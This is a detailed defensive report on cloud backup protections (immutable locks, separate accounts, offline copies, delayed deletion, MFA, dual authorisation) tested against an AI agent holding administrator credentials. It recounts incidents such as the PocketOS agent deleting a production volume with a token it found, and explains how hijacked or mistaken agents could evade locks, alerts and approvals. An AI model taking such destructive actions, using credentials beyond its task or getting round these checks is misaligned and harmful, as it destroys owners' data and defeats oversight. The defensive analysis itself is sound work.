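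## Which backup defences hold whoever holds the credentials?

Alerts and human responses often come too late to stop an AI agent, so recovery may depend on how the storage system handles the delete request. Every backup defence can be tested by asking whether a usable copy of the data would still exist a week after a delete request from someone with valid administrator credentials and a believable reason, such as an agent that the online shop has told to cut its storage bill.

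A request to delete old backups to free up space passes every sign-in check if it comes with valid credentials, and it gets past anyone who has to approve it because the reason is ordinary. A defence holds if its result doesn't depend on who is asking or why. An administrator here is someone who can do anything in the account that holds the live data, including change permissions. No defence works against an actor who administers every system the shop uses.

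The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* (November 2024) suggest that a backup service could refuse destructive requests from all customer accounts, whether people or machines use them. Any exceptional deletion would then need approval through a separate channel that the customer and the service had agreed in advance. The principles are about ransomware and don't mention AI, but an AI agent's account is a machine account, so the suggestion covers it.

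### Immutable storage

An immutable backup holds against an agent only if the agent can't obtain any role that can lift the lock. Cloud providers often sell a removable lock and an irrevocable one under the same product name, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) does.

AWS keeps backups in containers called vaults, which a customer can lock in one of two modes. In governance mode, any user with the right permissions can remove the lock. In compliance mode, the customer chooses a grace period of at least 72 hours, during which the lock can still be removed. After that, nobody can remove it or delete a backup early, not even AWS or the root user, the account's most powerful login.

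S3, AWS's file storage service, has the same two modes for individual files, as AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains.

| | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a vault's lock | One request from a user with permission | Possible only during the grace period |
| Deleting a locked S3 file early | Needs a special permission and an extra line in the request | Possible only by deleting the whole AWS account |
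| Correcting a retention period that is too long | An authorised user can shorten it | Nobody can shorten it |

Governance mode does not hold against an administrator, who either has permission to remove the lock or can grant it to themselves. It is still useful against an agent with a narrower role, provided the agent can't obtain a broader one. AWS also suggests testing retention settings in governance mode before making them irrevocable, which is sensible as long as somebody then makes the change.

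It is easy to create the weaker governance lock by mistake, because the command that locks a vault creates a compliance lock only if it includes the length of the grace period. That period can be anything from three to 36,500 days, so even a compliance lock can stay removable for about a century. A vault's status reads "Locked: true" even during the grace period, but the lock date shows when the lock becomes permanent.

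Removing a lock at least leaves a record. *AWS Backup Vault Deleted or Vault Lock Removed*, an alert rule from the security software company Elastic, checks for this every five minutes and rates it high severity. The copy of the rule on detection.fyi lists planned vault retirements and lock changes by infrastructure teams as sources of false alarms, and suggests excluding known administrator roles once somebody has checked them. If the shop's agent works under an excluded role, it could remove the lock without setting off the alert.

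When S3 receives an ordinary delete request for a locked file, it reports success and places a marker over the file. The file then looks deleted, but the locked version remains underneath. S3 refuses a delete request only if it names the specific version. An agent that receives the success message has no reason to look for a way round the lock. However, the shop's programs will also find the file missing until somebody removes the marker.

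In governance mode, a script has to add the extra line that overrides the lock, but AWS's website adds it by default, so an administrator who clicks "delete" there can override the lock without intending to. An agent that sends its own requests would probably be refused at first, but it could find the missing line in AWS's documentation. S3 also offers a "legal hold", which any user with the relevant permission can remove.

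Microsoft offers a similar choice for Azure's backup vaults. A customer can enable immutability, which blocks early deletion, and either leave it unlocked, so that an administrator can disable it, or lock it permanently. Microsoft reported that Storm-0501 removed some immutability policies but not others. Those policies belong to a separate Azure storage feature, but a similar difference in locking probably explains the mixed result.

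#### What an irrevocable lock misses

Even an irrevocable lock protects only the copies in the locked vault. Azure's vault immutability doesn't cover what Microsoft calls operational backups, such as those of disks and files, so a company could lock its vault and still have backups elsewhere that can be deleted.

Locking existing backups doesn't guarantee that new ones will be made or kept for long. In an immutable Azure vault, an administrator can still change the backup schedule, or stop backing up a machine while keeping its old copies. In S3, a retention period set on an individual file overrides the storage area's default, so a program that writes backups could protect each new one for only a day. Customers can set limits on retention periods, but an administrator may be able to change those limits.

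The NCSC points out that an attacker who can delete the encryption key doesn't need to delete the backup, which is useless if nobody can read it. If the shop encrypts its locked backups with a key that it manages in its production account, the agent may be able to destroy the key, and the lock on the backups doesn't prevent that. AWS also warns that disabling a machine image, the template for a virtual server, temporarily blocks restoring from it, even if the image is in a locked vault. An administrator can reverse that, but may lose time working out why the restore failed.

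The last gap is account closure. When a customer closes an AWS account, AWS suspends it for 90 days and then deletes its vaults' contents, even if the vaults are locked. If an agent can close the account, the irrevocable lock only delays deletion by 90 days, which should be long enough for someone to notice the closure.

An irrevocable lock also makes mistakes permanent. In *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, a question on AWS's support forum, a customer had accidentally put a backup with unlimited retention into a locked vault and asked how to get rid of it. They were told that neither they nor AWS could change the lock. AWS's documentation warns about this mistake because the customer keeps paying for the storage. Setting a maximum retention period in advance makes the vault refuse new backups that exceed it. An agent that can create backups could make the same mistake many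 times in a minute, so the maximum is worth setting before an agent gets that permission.

### A copy in a separate trust domain

Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, argues in *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) that backups in the same account and under the same roles as the agent are insufficient as a last resort. It recommends its own write-once backups, which stay on the same platform as the live data but which it says even the account administrator can't alter. If that claim is right, the limit on the administrator's authority protects the backups, and they don't have to be stored elsewhere.

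A copy in a separate trust domain also limits what the agent can do. Suppose the shop sends its backups to a second cloud account with a different administrator. Even if the agent has full control of the first account, it can't delete anything in the second because its credentials have no authority there. In guidance published in May 2026, AWS says that the recovery environment's identities, keys and network paths shouldn't share a trust boundary with production. It recommends three kinds of account: one for the live systems, one that controls the backup vault, and an isolated one for restoring and checking the data.

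This defence works only if the agent has no way into the second account. The most obvious way in is a stored credential. An engineer who manages both accounts may have logins for both on her laptop, and an agent running there may be able to use either one. The agent's effective permissions then cover both accounts, even though the company's diagrams show them as separate.

Shared automation is harder to spot. Many companies define their cloud systems in code, and an automated pipeline updates the systems when the code changes. If the shop's pipeline manages both accounts, it needs credentials for both. An agent that can edit the code could remove the backup vault from it, and the pipeline would then try to delete the vault, even though the agent had never seen a credential for the second account. A reviewer might see only a few deleted lines in a commit labelled as a clean-up.

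Grigorev had a simpler version of this problem at DataTalks.Club, where one Terraform command deleted both the database and its snapshots. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (published as alexeyondata), he says he had to pay 10% more for faster Amazon support. The recovery depended on a hidden copy that AWS had kept, according to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview by Rootly, which sells incident-management software. Grigorev now exports his backups to storage that is separate from the database and outside Terraform's control.

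AWS advises customers to list every link between their accounts, such as roles that one account lets another use and permissions to use another account's encryption keys. It also acknowledges that its recovery plan assumes attackers did not target the code and pipelines that describe the systems. That assumption is less likely to hold for a coding agent than for most intruders, because the agent works on that code every day.

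The accounts in AWS's plan all belong to one AWS Organization, a group of accounts managed together. The policies that restrict the backup account are set at the top of that group, so an agent with the management account's credentials may be able to loosen them. A copy in another member account is therefore not fully outside the agent's trust domain.

#### How the copy gets there

The shop's production account can send copies to the backup account, or the backup account can fetch them. If production sends them, it needs a credential for the backup account, which the agent may be able to read. That credential should therefore let its holder add new copies but not change or delete old ones.

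An agent that can only add copies can still do damage. The NCSC warns that an attacker could flood a backup store with corrupted copies, and advises keeping backups for a fixed period rather than a fixed number. Suppose the shop keeps its latest 30 backups and an agent, trying to fix a failing job, runs it 30 times in an hour. The 30 new copies would push out a month of good ones, even though the agent deleted nothing. If the shop kept each backup for 30 days instead, the good copies would stay.

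The owner must also be able to reach the copies if the main account is gone. Railway's ordinary backups don't allow this, because customers can restore them only into the same project and environment. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a vault that can share its backups with other accounts for them to restore. This vault is always in compliance mode, with a minimum retention of seven days. AWS now also lets a group of approvers authorise recovery when the account that owns the vault is inaccessible.

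This vault is online, although "air-gapped" usually means physically disconnected. AWS stores the vault's contents in accounts that AWS owns, which are a separate trust domain from the customer's. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club also recovered through copies that a provider controlled, but neither owner had arranged those copies or knew how long the provider would keep them.

### An offline copy

While a drive is unplugged, it receives no requests, so nobody can delete its contents remotely, whatever credentials they hold. No other defence is as clearly independent of credentials.

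An offline backup drive has to be connected at some point for anyone to update it. *Offline backups in an online world*, a 2019 post by NCSC researcher James L, says at least one backup should be offline at any given time. Suppose a shop has one backup drive and connects it every Sunday to copy the week's orders. If an agent wipes all connected storage during the copy, the shop loses both the orders and their backup. If the shop alternates between two drives, it still has the other one, with data up to the previous Sunday. The second drive doesn't make the newest backup any more recent, but it means one copy is always offline.

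James L points out that the popular 3-2-1 rule, which asks for three copies on two devices with one offsite, doesn't require any copy to be offline. A company can therefore follow the rule and still have all three copies within an agent's reach.

An offline copy goes out of date between backups. Just before the next Sunday, the shop's newest offline copy is a week old, and restoring it would lose a week of orders. Connecting the drive daily would reduce the loss to a day, but somebody would have to do it seven times as often, and something could go wrong each time.

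Recovery from an offline copy is also slow. Somebody has to fetch the drive, connect it to a clean machine and copy the data back. Copying ten terabytes at 100 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours, and checking the result takes longer still. An offline copy is therefore better kept as a last resort, and most organisations would want a locked online copy for everyday accidents.

James L also describes how to take cloud storage "offline" between backups by withdrawing the backup program's credentials and refusing connections. He says this gives the same confidence as unplugging a drive. That is reasonable for the threat he had in mind, ransomware on a computer that could reach the storage. But the rule that refuses connections is a setting in the cloud account. An agent that administers the account could change it, so the storage is offline to that agent only if someone else controls the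 setting.

### Delayed deletion

Under delayed deletion, the storage system accepts a delete request and makes the data look deleted, but keeps it recoverable for a fixed time. The system doesn't refuse the agent's request, so the agent has nothing to work around. The delay also doesn't interfere with routine deletions, so a provider can turn it on for every customer.

The delay has to be long enough for somebody to notice the deletion and cancel it, and it has to cover every interface that can delete the data. Railway's 48-hour window did not protect PocketOS because it covered the dashboard but not the API. In sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a staff member said the dashboard had offered the window for some time before the incident.

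A careful customer who tested the feature by deleting a spare volume in the dashboard would have seen the option to undo it, and could easily have concluded that volumes were safe. Finding the gap requires testing the route an agent would use, usually the API or a command-line tool.

The third condition is that nobody with the agent's access can end the delay early. The NCSC says customer accounts shouldn't be able to delete or overwrite anything in the area that holds deleted data. If an administrator can empty that area, an agent with the same access may do so when told to free up space. The NCSC also says alerts should reach the owner even if the company's systems are down.

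S3 has a newer option that combines a lock with a guaranteed delay. AWS calls it variable retention and suggests it as a recovery window against ransomware or accidental deletion. The customer places a hold on a file and chooses a duration. Releasing the hold doesn't make the file deletable straight away:

earliest deletion date = date the hold is released + duration

Suppose the shop sets a duration of 30 days and an agent releases the hold on 1 June. If the version is in compliance mode, nobody can delete it before 1 July. The agent can't get around this by first shortening the duration to one day, because S3 never brings forward a date it has already calculated. The shop has 30 days to notice after anyone releases the hold, and it can still delete old files eventually.

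#### The schema that Railway could not bring back

Delayed deletion of disks doesn't protect data that somebody destroys inside a disk. In about early May 2026, shortly after Railway published its account of the PocketOS recovery, a Railway customer lost the bookings, customer records and financial records of a children's science-education business in this way. The customer asked for help about 20 minutes later, in docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*.

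The cause was a single database command that dropped a schema (a named group of tables) and everything in it. It is unclear from the thread whether a person or an AI agent sent the command. The customer's dashboard listed no backups, and Railway first said it could do nothing without them.

The customer then pointed to the "disaster backups" mentioned in Abdelwahab's post about PocketOS. Railway replied that the two cases were very different, because its safeguards protect against deleting a volume through its own API. Here, the volume was intact and working, and the command was a valid user action inside the database. Railway said it couldn't reverse individual database commands for a customer who had made no backups.

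This is the distinction between the control plane and the data plane, and the customer accepted it. But the reply doesn't fully explain why Railway couldn't help. A copy of the whole volume from the previous night would have contained the missing tables, however they were destroyed. Railway may keep such copies only for hardware failures and deleted volumes, or may be unwilling to restore them for one customer's mistake. The customer ended the thread by complaining, fairly, that the post had "arguably created the impression" of wider protection than Railway provides.

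A scheduled backup from the night before would have restored everything except the morning's changes, so the customer went too far in asking Railway to say clearly that its backup feature doesn't protect against dropped tables. Railway's ordinary backups are more useful here than they were to PocketOS, because dropping a schema leaves the volume and its backups in place.

The customer also suggested that Railway's databases should come with a trigger, a rule inside the database that reacts to destructive commands. A trigger that blocked them could have prevented this loss, and it might stop an agent making an honest mistake. But a database administrator could switch it off, so, like a governance lock, it doesn't hold against someone with administrator credentials. The customer had saved a copy of the database's files before any restart and was trying to rebuild the tables from the database's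 log, but the thread ends before the result.

### Three actors, four defences

The table shows how the four defences work against an outsider who has just broken in, an outsider who has become an administrator, and an AI agent with an administrator's credentials. "Administrator" again means an administrator of the account that holds the live data.

| Defence | Outsider before escalation | Outsider with administrator rights | AI agent with administrator rights |
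|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable storage | Holds, even with a removable lock | Holds only if the lock is irrevocable | Holds only if the lock is irrevocable, though a mistaken agent may give up at a removable one |
| Copy in a separate trust domain | Holds | Holds unless the intruder finds a credential or a link between the accounts | Holds unless the agent can read a credential or change shared automation |
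| Offline copy | Holds | Holds while disconnected | Holds while disconnected |
| Delayed deletion | Hardly needed, because the outsider can't yet delete much | Holds if it covers every interface, nobody can cut it short and staff notice in time | Holds on the same conditions, but the deletion may be the first warning |

The outsider with administrator rights and the agent get almost the same results because the storage system receives the same request from both. The differences arise before the request. An intruder has to find the links between a company's accounts, which takes time and may trigger an alert, while an agent may use those links every day as part of its job maintaining the pipeline. Separate accounts that share a pipeline are therefore probably weaker against an agent than against an intruder of similar skill.

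A removable lock may work better against a mistaken agent than against an attacker like Storm-0501, because the agent may give up when the lock blocks it, while Storm-0501 went looking for the lock to remove it. A removable lock is therefore worth keeping if an irrevocable one would be too costly, but it shouldn't be relied on, since an agent told to free up space may remove it too.

An intruder is also more likely than a mistaken agent to plan around a defence. After a week in the network, they might wait until the offline drive is connected, or start deleting on the Friday before a public holiday. A mistaken agent wouldn't choose its moment, though it could act at a bad one by chance. A hijacked agent could time its actions as carefully as the person who planted its instructions.

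A protected backup doesn't help if the data was already damaged when it was copied, so backups have to be kept long enough to include one made before the damage began. Someone also has to restore backups regularly and check the restored data, because, as AWS notes, a successful restore shows only that the backup was readable.

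## Which backup defences assume an outsider?

Locks, separate accounts and offline copies matter once somebody can send a delete request. Most ransomware advice covers the earlier stages, when an intruder is still trying to gain that access, and roughly follows the order of the intruder's route.

Google Cloud defines ransomware as code "created by a third party to infiltrate your systems" and says attacks most often begin with a phishing email or a software flaw. Its advice starts with an inventory of resources and multi-factor authentication for all user accounts, followed by data protection, network security, protection of running software, detection and recovery. Mandiant's 2026 guide, by McWhirt and colleagues, covers internet-facing systems first and critical assets, including backups, second. It then covers movement between office machines, exposed credentials, and the pipelines that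 release code. The 2023 edition of CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide* puts offline backups first, then arranges its advice by how intruders get in, such as through unpatched servers and stolen passwords.

The guidance covers backups, but many of the other controls work only if the attacker starts without access, and an agent with working credentials already has it.

### Multi-factor sign-in

The PocketOS agent attached a stored token to its request, and Railway accepted the token. Because the agent never signed in, it did not have to provide a second factor.

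Cloud providers have made the second factor close to compulsory for people. Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication* announced that Azure would start requiring it in October 2025 before users could manage resources. The rule covers even the emergency accounts that companies keep in case they lock themselves out. It exempts workload identities, the accounts that programs use. The exemption makes sense because an unattended script can't approve a prompt on a phone, but it also lets an agent with a program's account delete a disk without a second factor. Automation that runs under a person's account is not exempt.

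An agent on an engineer's laptop may not need the exemption either. If the engineer signed in with a second factor that morning, the commands the agent runs may be able to use that session.

The fix is to require the second factor for the deletion itself. AWS's documentation page on virtual servers, *Amazon EC2*, includes a sample policy that lets a user do anything with the servers except stop or terminate one without proving a second factor. To do either, the user exchanges a long-lived key and a code from a device for temporary credentials that record the second factor. AWS's *Secure API access with MFA* explains that the long-lived key can't satisfy such a rule by itself, and that temporary credentials obtained without a code don't record a second factor. The online shop could write the same rule for requests that delete snapshots and backup vaults.

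The rule is easy to get wrong because a request made with a long-term key contains no information about a second factor. The value AWS checks is then missing rather than "false", so a rule that refuses only requests whose value is "false" lets the request through. The sample policy avoids this by also refusing requests where the value is missing. AWS describes a rule that requires a code from people on its website but not from command-line users with long-term keys. An owner who tested that rule in a browser would see the prompt and think the rule worked.

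A second-factor check also doesn't show that the person is still present later in the session. The policy in AWS's *Amazon S3* refuses access to a production storage area unless the user has passed such a check in the last 30 minutes. If an engineer enters a code at nine and leaves an agent running in her session until the evening, the policy blocks the agent from half past nine, but the agent needs only seconds to do damage before then. Requiring a new code for each manual deletion of a backup would be safer, and people would rarely have to enter one if old backups expire automatically.

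The agent must not be able to supply the second-factor code itself. McWhirt and colleagues rank hardware keys and passkeys as the strongest second factors and emailed codes as the weakest, partly because an attacker who can read the victim's email can read the codes. Many agents can read their users' email too. McWhirt and colleagues also warn that anyone who copies the secret seed behind an app's codes can generate the same codes. An engineer who keeps the seed in a file on her laptop may have given the agent both factors. A hardware key that she has to touch avoids this problem.

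### Network segmentation and private endpoints

Segmentation divides a network into parts and limits the traffic between them, so that someone who breaks into a receptionist's computer can't reach the backup servers from it. A private endpoint gives a cloud service an address inside the company's network, so the company can switch off access from the internet. Microsoft recommends them for Azure storage. McWhirt and colleagues recommend that companies isolate their backup systems and let administrators reach them only from dedicated, locked-down computers. They call the network the "final line of defense" for the software that manages virtual machines once an attacker has the credentials.

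That advice helps against a thief who has a password but is connecting from the wrong place. An agent that maintains the shop's servers probably runs on one of them, or on an engineer's laptop whose traffic the network lets through. If the engineer also runs the agent on the locked-down computer, it is on the one machine from which the backup network accepts connections.

Network rules can also fail to cover some Azure requests. A private endpoint for a storage account controls the route to the files inside it (the data plane), but a request to delete the whole account takes a different route, through Azure's management interface. An administrator can change the network rules too, as Storm-0501 did when it used its Owner role to open storage accounts that had not been reachable from outside.

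Segmentation is useful again if the company puts the agent outside the barrier. McWhirt and colleagues advise blocking servers from contacting any internet address that isn't on an approved list, largely so that a backdoor can't reach its operator. The same restriction on the PocketOS agent's workspace would have blocked its request, unless the staging task required access to Railway's API. Neither first-hand account makes clear whether it did.

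An agent that manages cloud resources needs to reach the provider, and a firewall that filters by address then gives little protection. In the command that Abdelwahab reproduces, the request goes to a general address for Railway's API, and the instruction to delete a volume is inside the message. The firewall would treat a request to list the volumes and a request to delete one in the same way. The company has to distinguish between them in the agent's permissions.

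### Malware scanning and endpoint protection

Endpoint protection is security software that looks for harmful programs and suspicious behaviour on a company's computers. It has several chances to detect the typical attack Google Cloud describes, in which the ransomware installs itself, contacts a server for encryption keys, spreads through the network and encrypts files.

An agent can delete a cloud disk without installing anything. The PocketOS agent used curl, a standard tool for sending web requests, to delete data on Railway's machines, where PocketOS had no scanner. Storm-0501 also destroyed data through Azure's ordinary management functions, so malware scanning already misses some outsiders.

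Security companies have also begun to look for destructive uses of ordinary tools. McWhirt and colleagues list detection rules that include one for overwriting a disk with dd, a common copying utility, and one for suspicious use of wbadmin, Windows' own backup command. Such rules might catch an agent that wipes a local disk, but they apply to commands on the company's computers. A scanner on the engineer's laptop would detect curl making a web request, which it does many times a day.

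The service that carries out the request therefore has to check it. McWhirt and colleagues advise companies to limit mass wipes on the platforms they use to manage staff laptops and phones, where the platform offers such a limit. Without one, an attacker who takes over the platform can erase every enrolled device within minutes with a legitimate command. A storage provider could cap deletions in the same way, although only a cap of zero would have saved PocketOS. Zero is a reasonable cap for backups, and the simplest way to set it is to withhold permission to delete them.

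### Blocks on privilege escalation

Many ransomware controls are meant to stop an intruder with an ordinary account from becoming an administrator. Microsoft, for example, has cut the permissions of the type of synchronisation account that Storm-0501 used to explore its victim's cloud directories.

Grigorev's agent didn't need more privileges, because he had already let it run a tool that could destroy both of his websites. The PocketOS agent got its power from a file it could already read, and operating systems don't treat opening a readable file as an attack. A block on new role assignments would have stopped neither agent, because no account gained a role in either case.

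The fix is to leave fewer credentials where the agent can find them. McWhirt and colleagues recommend scanning continuously for passwords and tokens left in code, replacing tokens on a schedule, requiring approval before ordinary users create API keys, and giving AI agents "strictly scoped permissions". A scan of the company's code would miss a token in an engineer's personal folder, so somebody should also search from the account the agent runs under and check what each token found there allows, to establish the agent's effective permissions.

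The guide also recommends just-in-time access, which grants administrator rights for one task and then removes them automatically. If the token Crane created for his domain work had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless when the agent found it. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens. Just-in-time access protects less against an agent whose task is to delete things, because the agent will ask for the rights, give a believable reason and quite possibly receive them.

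### "Type DELETE to confirm"

Dashboard warnings are meant for people, who may click the wrong button but will often stop when told what they are about to lose. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane's list of what Railway's API lacked, including "type DELETE to confirm" and a warning that the volume held production data.

Railway had built protections into its dashboard. Abdelwahab says that customers had to confirm the deletion of a project and review many changes before they took effect. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) described a deletion made through the API, without those protections. The customer had two volumes attached at the same place, which stopped a database from starting, and deleted the one that held the production data.

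A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses" the dashboard's 48-hour delay and that the documentation described the deletion as permanent. When Crane reported his own loss, Railway's chief executive answered that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. He added that Railway had "evals" (tests) for this. He may have been thinking of Railway's own agent, but less than two weeks earlier his support staff had explained the same behaviour to a customer as a documented feature.

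Copying the dashboard's prompt into the API would not do much, because an agent or a script can include the word DELETE as easily as the rest of the request. The prompt works on people by making them hesitate, and there is little reason to expect it to have that effect on an agent.

A confirmation that tests what the sender believes would be more useful. Suppose Railway required every request to delete a volume to name the volume's environment, and refused the request if the answer was wrong. If the PocketOS agent really thought it was deleting a staging volume, it would have answered "staging", and Railway could have refused. The agent might then have looked up the correct answer and tried again, but it would have had to write "production" to do so. A hijacked agent would write that without trouble, and so would an agent the shop had told to clear out old production backups.

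The stronger fix is to let the agent propose a deletion but not complete it. Abdelwahab says Railway's own agent, which works inside the dashboard, already has to leave destructive changes for the user to review. For outside agents and scripts, Railway delays the deletion instead of prompting the user. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says an "overeager agent" can no longer wipe out data "in a single round-trip".

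### Keeping quiet about where the backups are

Official guidance doesn't recommend secrecy as a defence, but many organisations benefit from it unintentionally. Storm-0501 had to map its victim's cloud before it could delete the backups, and a defender may notice this kind of mapping.

Good practice removes this advantage against insiders. Google Cloud tells customers to keep an inventory of their resources and describe their infrastructure in code. McWhirt and colleagues call for thoroughly documented recovery processes and trained staff. A company that follows this advice has written down where its backups are and how to restore them, because staff need to know this in an emergency. An engineer who gives a coding agent the company's documentation to help it do its job also gives it this information.

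At PocketOS, ignorance made things worse. Crane said he hadn't known that wiping a volume deletes its backups, which he said was "buried" in Railway's documentation. The agent wrote afterwards that it hadn't read the documentation either. Crane could have kept another copy elsewhere if he had known. The same knowledge might have made the agent more careful, though an agent that acts on one guess may also act on others.

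To guard against a mistaken agent, it is probably safer to state plainly which copies are backups and that nothing may delete them. But a hijacked agent could use the same note to find the backups. The shop can therefore write the note safely only if the copies stay protected when everyone knows where they are, which requires an irrevocable lock or an account the agent can't reach.

### Which actor does each control stop?

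The early controls are still worth having, because most attackers in the ransomware cases start outside and have to get past them. Giving up multi-factor sign-in to pay for a locked vault would be a mistake, because locked backups can restore deleted files but can't undo data theft.

The same controls limit an outsider who tries to use the company's agent. A second factor on the account that gives the agent its instructions stops a stranger from simply signing in and issuing new ones. Limits on outbound traffic make it harder for a hijacked agent to send the company's files to the attacker. Google Cloud also recommends email filters that quarantine phishing messages and dangerous attachments, which may remove some planted instructions before an agent reads them. But these filters are designed to catch attempts to deceive people, so an ordinary-looking complaint with one planted instruction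 could easily pass.

A mistaken agent can do less harm if its token has few permissions and its workspace is confined. These limits also help against ransomware, since an intruder can do little with a stolen token that is short-lived and has few permissions. If money is short, fixes that work against both mistaken agents and intruders should probably come first.

If a shop has all six protections discussed here, a stranger on the internet may have to defeat several of them to reach its backups. None of the six would stop an agent that runs on the shop's server under a role that can delete backups. The agent never signs in, is already inside the network, uses no malware and doesn't need a stronger role. It is never shown a prompt, and it has read the recovery instructions. An auditor would therefore be wrong to count every control as protection for the backups without asking whom it stops.

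The auditor could have found this out by writing down the exact request that would delete the newest backup, with the agent's credentials attached, and asking which controls would examine it. A control that checks only how the sender signed in last week, or whether a file on the laptop contains a virus, would not examine that request, but a rule at the storage service that refuses the deletion would.

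| Control | What it assumes about the actor | Repair for an agent that is already inside |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor sign-in | Has to sign in, and lacks the second factor | Require a fresh second factor for the deletion, from a device the agent can't use |
| Network segmentation and private endpoints | Sends requests from the wrong place | Confine the agent's workspace and allow outbound traffic only to addresses its task needs |
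| Malware scanning and endpoint protection | Brings a harmful program or behaves unusually on a company computer | Check the request at the storage service, and withhold permission to delete backups |
| Blocks on privilege escalation | Starts with few permissions | Remove stored tokens, narrow the agent's role and make its credentials expire |
| Confirmation prompts | Is a person who will read the warning and hesitate | Refuse requests that name the wrong environment, and hold deletions for review or delay them |
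| Secrecy about backup locations | Has to search for the backups | Assume the agent knows, and rely on locks and separate accounts |

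## What can be borrowed from the handling of human insiders?

Employers had to protect data from their own administrators long before they gave accounts to AI agents, and some of the failures ended in court. In 2015, a former IT employee named Stafford broke into his old company's network. According to SecurityWeek, he erased every file storage drive used by its Washington office, then changed the password of the system that managed the drives.

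Backups limited the damage. The Washington staff had no files for about three days, until the company restored them. The company permanently lost the customer and user data newer than its last backup. The changed password also slowed the people trying to find out what had happened.

The Department of Justice says Stafford tried to connect from home about 13 times on 11 August with credentials that weren't his, and about 17 more times after the company had told him to stop. In September he used a former co-worker's credentials to try to reach and wipe a storage system in the Baltimore office that he had once maintained, but he failed. Closing a dismissed administrator's own account is therefore not enough, because he may have other people's passwords and still knows where the storage is.

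The Department of Justice says another administrator, Polequaptewa, deleted files belonging to his employer, Blue Stone, including backups held by a third party, and that the company spent more than $50,000 restoring its system. His access evidently extended to those backups even though they were kept offsite.

### Least privilege, separation of duties and dual authorisation

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) is the usual source for the principle of least privilege, and applies it to programs as well as users. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle fits a mistaken AI agent at least as well as a dishonest employee. They added that the principle leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody suspects misuse.

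Cloud providers offer ready-made roles that follow the principle. Microsoft's *Use Azure role-based access control to manage Azure Backup recovery points* describes a role that can do everything a backup contributor can except destructive operations, such as stopping a backup and deleting its data. An agent that runs the online shop's backups could have that role, and an agent that only reports failed backups could have a read-only one.

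Least privilege gives much less protection when the job is to delete things. An agent that clears out old backups needs permission to delete backups, and a provider can't easily restrict that permission to the ones that are no longer needed.

Separation of duties divides a job so that no one person can complete it. Clark and Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) gives the example of a purchase, in which one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment. A clerk who could do all four could pay an invented supplier for goods that never came. The paper's basic rule is that whoever creates or certifies a procedure may not run it, at least on live data.

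Under that rule, a coding agent could write the shop's clean-up script, but somebody else would run it. An agent that manages the database could not change how long the shop keeps the backups.

Clark and Wilson accepted that the method fails if the people conspire, and suggested choosing them at random to make conspiracy harder. Random choice would not help much if a company split the duties between two agents running on the same model, because both could misread the same file name in the same way without conspiring.

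Dual authorisation requires two people to approve a single action. NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, applies it to backups in enhancement CP-9(7). An organisation that adopts the enhancement must enforce dual authorisation before anyone deletes or destroys the backup information it has specified. According to the accompanying discussion, the two approvers should be qualified to judge whether the deletion follows the organisation's policies, and the organisation should consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion.

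CP-9(7) is optional, since NIST leaves it out of its low, moderate and high baselines, the standard sets of controls for federal systems. A company can meet the high baseline and still let one administrator erase its backups. The enhancement also refers to "individuals", so on a strict reading it isn't met when an agent requests a deletion and one person approves it, because only one qualified individual has considered the request.

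### What Azure's second approver controls

Microsoft sells multi-user authorisation, a form of dual authorisation for Azure's backup vaults. The customer creates a separate resource called a Resource Guard and links the vault to it. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* explains that an administrator then needs permissions on both the vault and the Guard to perform a critical operation. The Guard's owner can refuse to grant permissions on the Guard.

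The operations that count as critical matter more than the name of the feature. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* compares what a single administrator can do with and without Resource Guard. Microsoft's best-practice page for its Chinese cloud gives further examples. *Protecting of Critical operations of backup using Azure Resource Guard*, a blog post from the feature's preview period, lists six types of request. The table combines these three sources.

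| Operation that needs the Guard | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Shortening the soft-delete period | Configuration guide |
| Turning soft delete off | Preview list |
| Stopping a backup and deleting its data | Configuration guide, preview list |
| Disabling immutability | Best-practice page |
| Changing a backup policy | Best-practice page, preview list |
| Changing the settings of a protected item | Preview list |
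| Restoring data | Best-practice page |
| Changing encryption settings | Best-practice page |
| Obtaining the vault's security PIN | Preview list |
| Removing multi-user authorisation itself | Configuration guide, preview list |

The preview list may be out of date, and the best-practice page gives its operations as examples, so a customer should try each request on a test vault. Every operation in the table concerns a backup vault, so an agent with the right role could still delete the live database, or a snapshot stored outside a vault, without anyone's approval.

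The Guard also has to be outside the agent's control. Microsoft's *Create a Resource Guard and enable Multi-user authorization in Azure Backup* tells customers to make sure the backup administrator doesn't have the Contributor role on the Guard. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard in Azure Backup* says putting the Guard in a different tenant gives the most protection. An agent with a Global Administrator account could take over a Guard in its own tenant, much as Storm-0501 took over its victim's subscriptions.

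Approving one change can also permit others. In the procedure Microsoft demonstrates, the approver uses a tool for temporary administrator rights to give the requester permissions on the Guard. Until those permissions expire, the requester could use them for other protected operations. An agent that asks to shorten one retention period and receives an hour's access may be able to stop a backup and delete the data in the same hour. A person should carry out the approved change instead of giving the agent the permission.

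Dual authorisation fails if the agent can act as the second approver, which might happen if an engineer holds both roles and leaves an agent running in a session signed in to both. It could also fail if a company uses a second agent as the approver to save time, because both agents might read the same planted instruction.

It also fails if the approver accepts requests without checking them. Approval fatigue is less likely here than with an agent's everyday commands, since a vault should produce few of these requests. But a request to "remove expired recovery points to cut costs" looks harmless, and an approver who doesn't know which copies the shop depends on has no reason to refuse it.

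### Which staff practices carry over to agents?

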